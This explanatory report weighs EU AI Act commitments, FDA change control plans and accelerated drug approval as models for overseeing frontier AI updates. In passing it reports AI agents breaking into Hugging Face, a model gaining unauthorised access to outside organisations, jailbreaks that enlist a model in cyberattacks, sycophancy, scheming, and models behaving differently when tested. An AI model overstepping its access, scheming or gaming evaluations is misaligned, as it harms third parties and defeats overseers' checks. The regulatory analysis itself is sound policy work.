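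In practice, though, the AI Office would find it hard to tell on 5 October whether the developer had finished its assessment. A developer can state in a short interim report that the risks are acceptable even if its tests are incomplete. The samples and results that would show whether the tests were complete are in the part of the report that may be submitted later. The interim report could also list every planned test with its completion date, which would reduce this problem and take little extra work if the assessment was complete.

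Even when a report arrives on time, officials may first see the evidence on launch day, because the developer only has to give the AI Office access by the time it puts the model on the market. Officials don't approve the model. For an update, the developer must finish the report before the change goes live, but can wait five business days before sharing it. If the 15-day extension is added to those five days, as the wording suggests, officials could see the report about four weeks after the developer finished it.

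A finished assessment can also be poor, as METR found with Anthropic's report on misalignment. The code lets each developer define its own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, provided the levels are measurable and the developer justifies them. The rules prohibit deferring safety work, but a developer could present unfinished work as finished, and officials would be unlikely to notice until they had read the report.

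### How the Commission makes a promise binding

If a model turns out to be dangerous after release, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer to comply with the act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request that a risk be reduced only after an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". This condition does not apply to a request to withdraw or recall the model, which only has to be necessary and appropriate.

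The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". This allows the two sides to agree on a revision window for a model already in use.

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion releases a hosted model in January 2027. In March, researchers report that a jailbreak gets it to help with attacks on power companies. The case could proceed as follows:

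1. The AI Office asks for the developer's records on the jailbreak and the classifiers meant to stop it.
2. The records leave doubts, so the Commission decides to test the model. Its decision has to state what access it needs and by when. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows it to ask for the model's weights and for as much access as the developer's own employees have.
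3. The tests confirm the problem. In April the AI Office opens a dialogue, and the developer offers to limit the risky functions to vetted customers at once, to install a classifier by 1 June that blocks at least 95% of an agreed set of attacks, and to report the results every month until December.
4. The Commission makes these commitments binding and closes the case.

This is more precise than the agreement that brought back Claude Fable 5, where several commitments had no date or measurable result. Article 93 doesn't require dates or measurable results either. If the Commission accepted a promise to "work towards" better classifiers, making that promise legally binding would add little.

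If the risk is too urgent for a dialogue, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It must have grounds to fear serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and evidence that at first sight shows an infringement. Unlike Anthropic in the Fable 5 case, a developer in the EU would know what the authorities had to establish. A developer could still dispute the Commission's claim of urgency, since the regulation does not specify how serious or how likely the damage must be.

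### When a commitment fails

Suppose the classifier is not ready on 1 June, or blocks only 80% of the attacks. Article 93 does not set out what happens next. The procedural regulation fills part of the gap by providing that closing a case does not stop the Commission from reopening it. It gives the following grounds:

- the developer has not respected a binding commitment
- the measures have proved ineffective
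- the Commission closed the case on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
- the systemic risk from the model has changed significantly

If researchers find a second jailbreak in August that was possible all along, the developer may have kept every promise and told the truth, and the model's risk has arguably not changed, though people now know more about it. The Commission could argue that the first measures were ineffective, or it could rely on a ground outside the list, which is not exhaustive. A commitment to maintain the 95% rate against newly discovered attacks too would avoid this dispute, but a developer would be reluctant to make it.

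Article 101 of the act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For the developer in the example, the maximum would be €300 million. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Requests for information and other investigative steps restart that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

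Neither Article 93 nor the procedural regulation sets a specific fine for breaking a commitment. The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office also accept binding commitments about AI systems that developers build on their own models, such as a company's chatbot, and it expressly allows fines for breaking them. The AI Office can also charge a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. The procedural regulation for models mentions daily penalties in its rules on time limits but gives no amount.

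This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer that breaks a promise about labelling a chatbot's output could face an explicit daily penalty, but breaking one about a model's help with cyberattacks leads to a reopened case. Daily penalties suit deadlines particularly well because the amount owed rises until the developer has done the work, whereas a single fine long afterwards gives it less reason to hurry.

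The rules for AI systems are also clearer about outdated commitments, because they let a company ask the AI Office to reopen a case if the facts have changed materially. Article 93 contains no such right. If, in May, the developer in the example found a better defence than the promised classifier, it might still have to build the classifier or risk a breach. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing on the result and leaving the method open.

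Another difference is that the AI Office must publish the main content of its decisions on commitments about AI systems. Article 93 has no equivalent requirement, so customers might not learn what a developer had promised about the model they were using.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The procedural regulation followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Full enforcement was not due until August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

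The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

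On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German news summary.

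In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a recent Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

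Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that the break-in happened in July, before the Commission could enforce the rules. Another is that some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas withdrawal and recall are remedies for models on the market. The code of practice requires developers to manage risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development. But the code is voluntary, and a court might read the act more narrowly.

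The only enforcement reported by early December was requests and warnings. No published decision shows the Commission making commitments binding under Article 93, so it is unknown how specific it would require them to be or how quickly it would act on a breach. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but in the Fable 5 case the developer and the US government reached an agreement in less than three weeks.

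### Objections to the rules

Technology companies have objected mainly to the procedure. In April 2026 CCIA Europe, an industry association, called for stronger rights of defence, better protection of models during official tests and more legal certainty in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements*. The worry about security is reasonable, because the final regulation lets the Commission ask for a model's weights and require the developer to switch off logs of what officials do with its model. Switching off the logs makes it harder for the developer to notice a theft, but if they stayed on, the developer could see the official test questions and train its next model to pass. The regulation requires outside experts to follow security protocols, which reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it.

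Companies also complained during the drafting of the code that reporting every six months would divert safety engineers to redundant paperwork. The exception for models that have not changed partly addresses this complaint. Fixed intervals are useful because a developer may not notice, or may not want to notice, that its original case has weakened. Anthropic overlooked a gap in its weapons classifiers for eleven months, and an honest review every six months would have given it a chance to find the gap sooner.

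The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter worried instead that the AI Office would be too weak to use what developers sent it. In the statement published with the code, they called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit and 200 for the whole act, faster hiring and better pay for technical specialists. They also wanted a regular procedure for updating the chapter, for example every two years, with emergency changes in exceptional cases. Without such a procedure, developers could keep following safety rules that no longer suited their models.

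The AI Office's workload could be considerable. The same experts expected 5 to 15 developers to fall under the rules on systemic risk. If ten developers each had two models that required updated reports every six months, the office would receive 40 of these a year, in addition to reports on new models and incidents. The Digital Omnibus now requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", but does not specify a budget or staffing level.

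Lawmakers also let the AI Office decide whether to act. An early draft of the Omnibus would have required it to open proceedings if it reasonably suspected that an AI system broke the rules. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that governments made this optional, and the final law kept the change. Reopening a case after a broken commitment is also optional, for both AI systems and general-purpose models. A developer that misses its deadline therefore faces consequences only if the Commission has the staff to notice and chooses to pursue the case.

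## Medical devices: FDA plans for changes agreed before sale

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, so nobody has yet tested the AI Act's exception for changes described in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices before companies can sell them, already runs a similar scheme. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a new device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without another review.

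The FDA used to approve only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and it reviewed each significant update separately. This suited scanners and pacemakers better than software that can improve as it trains on more patients' data. In an April 2019 discussion paper, the agency proposed plans for agreeing on later changes to such software before it is sold. These plans are now the most developed legal arrangement of this kind.

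### What the law allows

Congress gave the FDA express authority over these plans in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024). The section covers devices that need full approval and those that need only clearance. To get clearance, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. A significant change normally requires a supplemental application for an approved device and a new notification to the FDA for a cleared one. Section 515C removes both requirements for changes consistent with an authorised plan.

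The text of the section in the U.S. Code sets an important condition. The FDA may authorise a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any change". A company whose software misses too many tumours in women therefore can't get it authorised by promising to retrain it within six months. The plan covers changes to a product that already meets the standard, so it does not permit deferred safety work. (The FDA does approve some drugs before the final evidence is in, but under separate rules.)

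Section 515C also guards against a gradual fall in standards for later products. Only the version of a device that the FDA originally authorised can serve as a predicate, the point of comparison for a new device. If a series of planned updates makes a device slightly worse, a competitor can't use the worse version as its predicate.

When a change falls outside the plan, the manufacturer has to follow the ordinary rules, which require a supplemental application or a new notification for a significant change but neither for a minor one. A change listed in the plan can still fall outside it if the result doesn't meet the plan's requirements. For example, if the plan allows retraining but requires 90% accuracy, an update that reaches only 85% is not consistent with the plan.

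FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* argued that the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for devices in general let plans cover fewer changes than Congress had allowed. On the blog's reading of the law, a plan could even change a device's intended use, provided the original device was safe and effective. The blog also noted that one of the FDA's examples, adding a size within the range already authorised, would probably need no submission anyway. The criticism of that example is fair, but there is good reason to be strict about new uses. Evidence that software works for one disease is little evidence of how it will do with another, so the FDA would be approving the change before anyone had relevant data.

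### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for AI software should contain. The FDA's current version (2025) recommends the same three parts:

- *Description of modifications*: each change the manufacturer intends to make.
- *Modification protocol*: how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update, including the results a change must achieve.
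- *Impact assessment*: the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

An invented example is a phone app that checks moles for skin cancer. The description might list retraining the app to work with three new phone cameras. The protocol could require the retrained app to detect at least 90% of cancers in 500 new photographs from each camera. The impact assessment might include the risk that a new camera would reproduce darker skin less accurately, and commit the manufacturer to testing photographs of darker skin separately.

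The guidance isn't legally binding, but its recommendations are demanding. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) summarizes the 2024 draft for devices in general, under which manufacturers should list each change individually and give the reason for it. A promise to "improve the algorithm" would not be specific enough. For several changes, the FDA recommends a table showing which parts of the protocol apply to each, which makes it easy to spot a change with no test.

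### One device through the process

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Distinguishing it from more than 200 similar diseases can require surgery to remove lung tissue. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the first update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

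The first version used only the scan. The second combines the first version with a new model that also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air a person can breathe out. If the breathing measurement is missing, the first version makes the assessment instead. The company trained the new model on data from patients who were not in the test group.

The plan required the updated software to meet the same targets as the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. The new version also had to be "non-inferior" to the old one, meaning the company had to show statistically that neither measure had fallen by more than ten percentage points.

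IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version found 37 of the 83 cases, three more than the old one, which raised sensitivity from 41.0% to 44.6%. It also wrongly flagged three fewer people without the disease, which raised specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, so the improvement could be due to chance. But the plan required evidence that the update was not much worse, and the results provided it. The plausible range for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1.

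The software was weakest among patients whose breathing was still fairly normal, and the update did not help there. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases in this group. The plan did not require an improvement, because it was meant to keep updates from making the device worse.

### How common the plans are

Most AI devices still do not have a change plan agreed before sale. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 of them (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where software usually performs a narrow task on a standard type of image.

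Research on quality has examined the devices more than the plans, with discouraging results. Only 45.8% of the public summaries for the 2024 devices reported the sex or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. An earlier review of 692 devices, cited in *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, found detailed performance results for 46.1% and a linked peer-reviewed publication for 1.9%. By 5 December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices, of which only three had been tested on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

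The plans themselves may be well written, but under them manufacturers usually test an update against the original device or its original targets. If the evidence for the original device is weak, an update can pass every test and still be of doubtful benefit to patients.

### How small losses add up

Even a well-written plan can let a device deteriorate. Suppose a program detects 90% of cancers, and its plan allows each update to lose up to two percentage points compared with the version it replaces. The manufacturer might accept small losses for good reasons, such as making the program work with a cheaper scanner. Ten updates in a row could each lose the full two points and still follow the plan, but the program would then detect only 70% of cancers. Among 1,000 people with cancer, it would miss 300 instead of the original 100.

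Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argued that software is at greater risk because companies can change it quickly and easily. They also noted that manufacturers have sometimes changed products mainly to extend a patent or make it harder for competitors to compare against them.

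Software can get worse over several updates even if each update has to improve something. Feng and colleagues counted an update as acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on any other. Suppose the first update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, and the second gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity. Both updates are acceptable under this rule, but together they leave the software 1.25 points worse on both measures.

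### Rules for approving updates

Feng and colleagues simulated six rules that a regulator could write into a plan. The simplest were to approve every update or none. Two others tested each update statistically, one against the last approved version and the other against the original.

The last two rules compared each update with every version approved so far. They also addressed a problem with repeated testing. If each test has a 5% chance of approving a bad update, a company that submits 20 bad updates can expect one to get through. The first of these rules therefore set an error budget:

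expected number of bad approvals in the last 15 periods ≤ 0.2

An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. A company that submits ten updates in that time has to divide the 0.2 among them, which allows an average error rate of 2% per update. The more updates it submits, the stricter the tests become.

The second rule let the budget grow when the software improved:

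expected number of bad approvals ≤ 0.2 × (1 + number of proven improvements)

A company with three proven improvements in the period would have a budget of 0.8. It could not increase its budget by switching back and forth between two equally good versions, because neither improves on the other.

The table gives the sensitivity of the approved software, averaged over 50 runs of each simulation. In the first two simulations, the sensitivity is measured at the end of each run. In the third, it is averaged over the whole run, which shows how quickly patients benefited from better versions.

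| Rule | Updates slowly get worse | Updates improve, then alternate between worse and better | Updates improve a lot each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | useless by the end | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all versions, fixed error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Compare with all versions, growing error budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |
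| Approve nothing | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

Comparing each update only with the last version allowed bio-creep, and sensitivity ended about seven points below the original's. Comparing updates with the original prevented this, but once the software had improved, a version much worse than the current one could still pass because it was better than the weak original. The two rules with error budgets avoided both failures. They delayed approval of good updates when the software was improving fast, though the final versions were about equally good under every rule that allowed updates.

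These results depend on fairly stable conditions. In another simulation, conditions changed so much that a model could be worse than its predecessor in one period and better in the next. Software updated under the rule with the fixed error budget ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original software would have had 77.3% if left unchanged. Feng and colleagues advised against using their rules in such conditions. They also acknowledged that their two rules with error budgets could not limit errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggested that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic rule for the updates in between.

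Fibresolve's plan has some protection against bio-creep because every version must meet the original targets. To prove a sensitivity above 30% on the same 300 patients, a new version would have to find about 33 of the 83 cases, only one fewer than the first version did. But a company that tests many updates on the same patients may eventually pick one that happens to suit those 300 people. Feng and colleagues avoided this by testing each update only on data collected after the company had proposed it.

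### What would carry over to frontier models

Fibresolve is used to answer one question, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the test patients to help establish the right answer. Frontier models have millions of uses, and developers had no tests for some of the models' most serious failures. A change control plan would probably have allowed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI could easily have listed its routine personality retraining in the plan and had no test for sycophancy.

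The approach would work better for some of the safeguards around a model. A classifier has a narrow job, and its accuracy can be measured much like a medical test's, by the share of harmful requests it blocks and the share of harmless ones it lets through. Before Claude Fable 5 was released, Anthropic and the government could have agreed on a plan for retraining the model's cybersecurity classifier whenever someone reported a new jailbreak. The plan could have required each new version to block the reported technique, do at least as well as every earlier version on a secret set of other attacks, and keep false alarms below an agreed limit.

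Such a plan might have shortened the 18-day suspension of Fable 5, but it would have needed some flexibility. The classifier that ended the suspension flagged more harmless requests than the one it replaced, so a strict limit on false alarms could have blocked the fix. The secret attacks would also need regular replacement because attackers adapt to each new defence. The rule with the fixed error budget failed under this kind of changing conditions.

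Comparing each version with all earlier ones would also be useful for AI models. OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Astra relied mostly on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the next version was compared with Astra. OpenAI promised to accept no further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" but did not say which model it would measure the loss from. If it used the most recent model each time, the limit would move with every release.

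The condition that the product must be safe without any later change would be the hardest to adopt. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 while outside testers were still finding universal jailbreaks. Under a rule like section 515C, a regulator would first have to decide whether the model was safe enough with those weaknesses, without counting a promise of better classifiers.

### Setting the requirements during training

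*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a way to approve frontier models without a standard list of requirements for all of them. It is based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Any model above a certain amount of training computation would go through four steps:

1. Before training, the developer gets permission from a regulator. It has to describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities will develop and have its safety and security measures verified.
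2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the results are checked against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions for legal use, and instructions for keeping the model safe after release.

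The second step partly solves the problem of unknown uses and failures, because the regulator writes the list once it can see which capabilities the model is developing. The instructions in the fourth step are the closest equivalent to a change control plan. They could specify how soon the developer must respond to a serious jailbreak and which changes require new experiments.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that it would be difficult to produce a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them. Its comparison with American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 with over ten million flights a year, makes this look easier than it is. Aviation regulators have had decades of crash investigations to learn what can fail, and aircraft don't behave differently when they recognise a test. *Certified Safe* also warns that a developer could avoid the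 process by using an uncertified model internally, so it recommends that regulation begin early in development.

### A safety case that expires

Another way to deal with unknown failures is to approve a system for only a short time. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The main claim in its safety case is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one injury, or a loss of over $10 million.

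The case divides this chance between possible causes. Deliberate misuse of the agent may account for 1 in 20,000, honest mistakes by the agent for 1 in 40,000, and scheming, where the agent secretly pursues its own goal, for another 1 in 40,000. These add up to 1 in 10,000, so if new evidence doubled the risk from mistakes, the company would have to reduce another risk or give up the claim.

The claim applies to one configuration, which consists of the model version, the software that runs it as an agent, and the agent's permissions. If RobotCorp moves to Gemini 2.6 or gives the agent access to another system, it has to repeat the tests. Until the agent passes, it can suggest code but cannot add any to the product. This is stricter than an FDA plan because no change is approved in advance and the claim expires after three months even if nothing has changed. The expiry matters because a model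 can become riskier without any update, for instance when someone publishes a new jailbreak.

An expiry date protects less against harm already set in motion, because the agent's code stays in robots that RobotCorp has sold. The case covers any harm over those robots' whole working life. If the company discovers scheming in the fourth month, it can shut down the agent at once, but it has to check every product containing the agent's code and perhaps recall some. The case relies on physical limits built into the robots to prevent injuries in the meantime.

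The example is also far from a finished safety case. RobotCorp has not gathered the evidence for its main controls, and nobody has worked out why 1 in 10,000 is the right figure. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not justify using the agent on this basis, so they instead considered whether RobotCorp should pay for more safety work. That is sensible for a company that can wait, but it would be harder for a frontier developer with a model already on sale. If its safety case expired, the developer would have to withdraw the model or let customers keep using it without a valid case.

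RobotCorp would also depend on Google to tell it when the model changed. If Google adjusted a hosted model without changing its name, the safety case would no longer be valid, and RobotCorp might not know. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend that developers give business customers a safety case for the model itself, listing the conditions under which it holds and the exact configuration it covers. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes a signed record for each release, which would let customers check which safety findings were unresolved and when the approval expired.

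## Accelerated drug approval and the Fermi reactor: authorised with safety work unfinished

Section 515C does not let a company sell a device that will be safe only after a later change. The FDA has had more freedom with drugs since 1992. Under accelerated approval, it can let a company sell a drug for a serious disease before the company has shown that patients benefit, provided the company finds out afterwards whether they do. In 1956, the US nuclear regulator similarly let a company start building a reactor near Detroit before finally deciding whether the reactor would be safe to run.

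### Selling a drug before the final trial

To get regular approval, a company usually has to show that its drug helps people live longer, feel better or function better. For accelerated approval, it can rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours in 40% of patients, although nobody yet knows whether those patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial on a timetable agreed with the FDA. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and may withdraw it if the trial fails or never finishes. The agency approves each use of a drug separately, so one drug can have several approvals at different stages.

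In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted from 1992 to 2021 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104 (34%), at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent over $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

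The 34% understates how often companies are late, because it leaves out trials that finished after their deadline and includes approvals whose deadlines had not yet passed. HCPLive reported on a study that found most trials had missed their agreed completion dates. The researchers said manufacturers "face few consequences for delays". The FDA has sometimes acted when a trial never finished, as in 2016, when it withdrew the fertility drug Luveris.

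More recent data are available for cancer drugs. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, traced 166 accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to full approval and 30 (18%) had been withdrawn. The other 34 (20%) were still unresolved at least 20 months after they were granted.

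### How many drugs turned out to help

A company can complete its confirmatory trial without answering the question that the FDA deferred, which is whether the drug lengthens or improves patients' lives. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff) covers 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, with a median follow-up of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%), or 51% if the seven with trials still running are excluded.

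The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine approvals became permanent without evidence of either benefit. *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), reports that of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, 40% rested on longer survival and 44% on progression-free survival, the time patients live before their cancer gets worse. Seven drugs won regular approval because they shrank tumours, the kind of early evidence that the confirmatory trial was supposed to improve on. The FDA converted one drug even though its confirmatory trial had failed.

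These results count as promises kept in a tally of completed trials, but many of them did not resolve the original uncertainty for patients. The FDA also gave up much of its power over the company when it converted the drug to regular approval.

### Makena

Makena was an injection for women pregnant with one baby who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks, which the agency thought would probably mean healthier babies. The trial had not shown fewer deaths or illnesses among newborns, and was not designed to. The dates below, up to the 2022 hearing, come from *Makena Withdrawal* (Brennan, 2019) and *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023).

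| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2009 | The confirmatory trial begins |
| February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
| October 2018 | The trial's last patient visit takes place |
| March 2019 | The manufacturer announces that the trial has failed |
| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 9–7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the manufacturer requests a hearing |
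| August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| October 2022 | At the hearing, advisers vote 14–1 against keeping Makena on sale |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws the approval |

The trial took almost nine years, even though it had begun before the approval. One reason may be that women in the United States could already get Makena by prescription, whereas in the trial they might have received a placebo. Pink Sheet's *AMAG's Makena* reports that the manufacturer said this made it harder to recruit high-risk American patients. Most of the more than 1,700 women who took part were in Russia and Ukraine. Meanwhile, Amag, which had bought Makena for $675 million in 2014, earned over $1 billion from it.

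The trial found that Makena neither reduced premature births nor improved babies' health. The trial was nearly four times as large as the one that supported the drug's approval, according to FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*. The drug stayed on the market for another four years, about a third of its total time on sale.

Part of that delay came from a real scientific dispute. Covis, which had acquired Amag, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk and that Makena might still help those at higher risk. It pointed to a subgroup of 87 women in that trial who seemed to benefit, and proposed limiting the drug to similar patients while it ran a new study. The FDA's drug centre replied that it had found no effect in any subgroup chosen in advance. The FDA had the better argument, because a company that searches a failed trial for a group that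 did well will often find one by chance.

The advisers also disagreed about whether the drug should stay on sale while it was tested again. One feared that few women would join a trial of a drug the FDA had withdrawn. The patient representative said that if she were offered a place in a trial while Makena was on sale, she would find a way to get the drug itself. FDA staff also said a new placebo-controlled trial would not be feasible while the drug remained approved. If the staff were right, the approval was making it harder to get the evidence it depended on.

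The rest of the delay was procedural. The hearing took place two years after the drug centre proposed withdrawal, and in the meantime the parties argued over documents and the questions for the advisers. In March 2023 Covis agreed to withdraw Makena but asked for time to let patients finish treatment and use up existing stocks, BioPharma Dive reported. The FDA refused and ended the approval immediately in April, two and a half years after first proposing it (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*).

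The inspector general later examined how the FDA had granted accelerated approval to 24 drugs and had concerns about three, which Pharmacy Times (2025) named as Makena, the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm and the muscular dystrophy drug Exondys. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisers or both, according to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.

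### What early access gave patients

People with a fatal illness may die before a confirmatory trial ends. Some would reasonably accept a drug whose benefit is uncertain, and a regulator that waited for complete evidence would be making that choice for them. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated what patients on Medicare, which covers mostly people over 65, had gained from 90 cancer approvals granted between 2012 and 2020.

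About 178,700 patients received these drugs before the FDA converted or withdrew the approvals, or before the end of 2020. Together they gained an estimated 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022. That averages about five months each, but three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the total. Almost half of the 90 approvals produced no gain in survival. About 17% of patients took a drug for a use that later lost its approval.

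These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions. Where insurance records did not show which of a drug's approved uses a patient was taking it for, Naci and colleagues assigned the patient to a use that extended survival, which increased the estimated gain. They also assumed no gain for drugs without survival data, which reduced it. The study did not measure quality of life, so it leaves out any relief from symptoms.

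Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. When Naci and colleagues assumed that the early period lasted no longer than 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost fell to about $179,000 per year of life gained. This was partly because less useful drugs tended to stay in the provisional stage for longer. Breast cancer drugs that extended survival spent an average of 16 months in that stage, compared with 36 months for those that did not. The benefits of early access therefore came mainly from a few very good drugs, and slow trials mostly added cost.

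The defence is also strongest where patients have no good alternative. It would be weaker for most users of a frontier model. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, for instance, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra.

### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more control over the promised trials. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, or to start within a set time afterwards. It must set the trial's conditions, which may include enrolment targets and other milestones, by the day of approval, according to RAPS, a professional society for drug and device regulation specialists. Companies must report progress every six months. The law also changed the procedure for withdrawing approvals, but not for cases already in progress, so Makena's case went ahead under the old rules.

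The FDA's figures supported the change. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that accelerated approvals for cancer drugs took an average of 3 years to convert to full approval if the confirmatory trial was running at the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it started later.

The law left open how far along a trial had to be. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft from that January, proposed that enrolment should generally have begun. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* points out that the draft sets no minimum number or percentage of patients. A trial with 10 of its planned 1,000 patients might therefore qualify, although the FDA would also consider how fast enrolment was progressing.

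The reform has affected at least one decision. In March 2024 the FDA rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of the enrolment status of its confirmatory trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'*.

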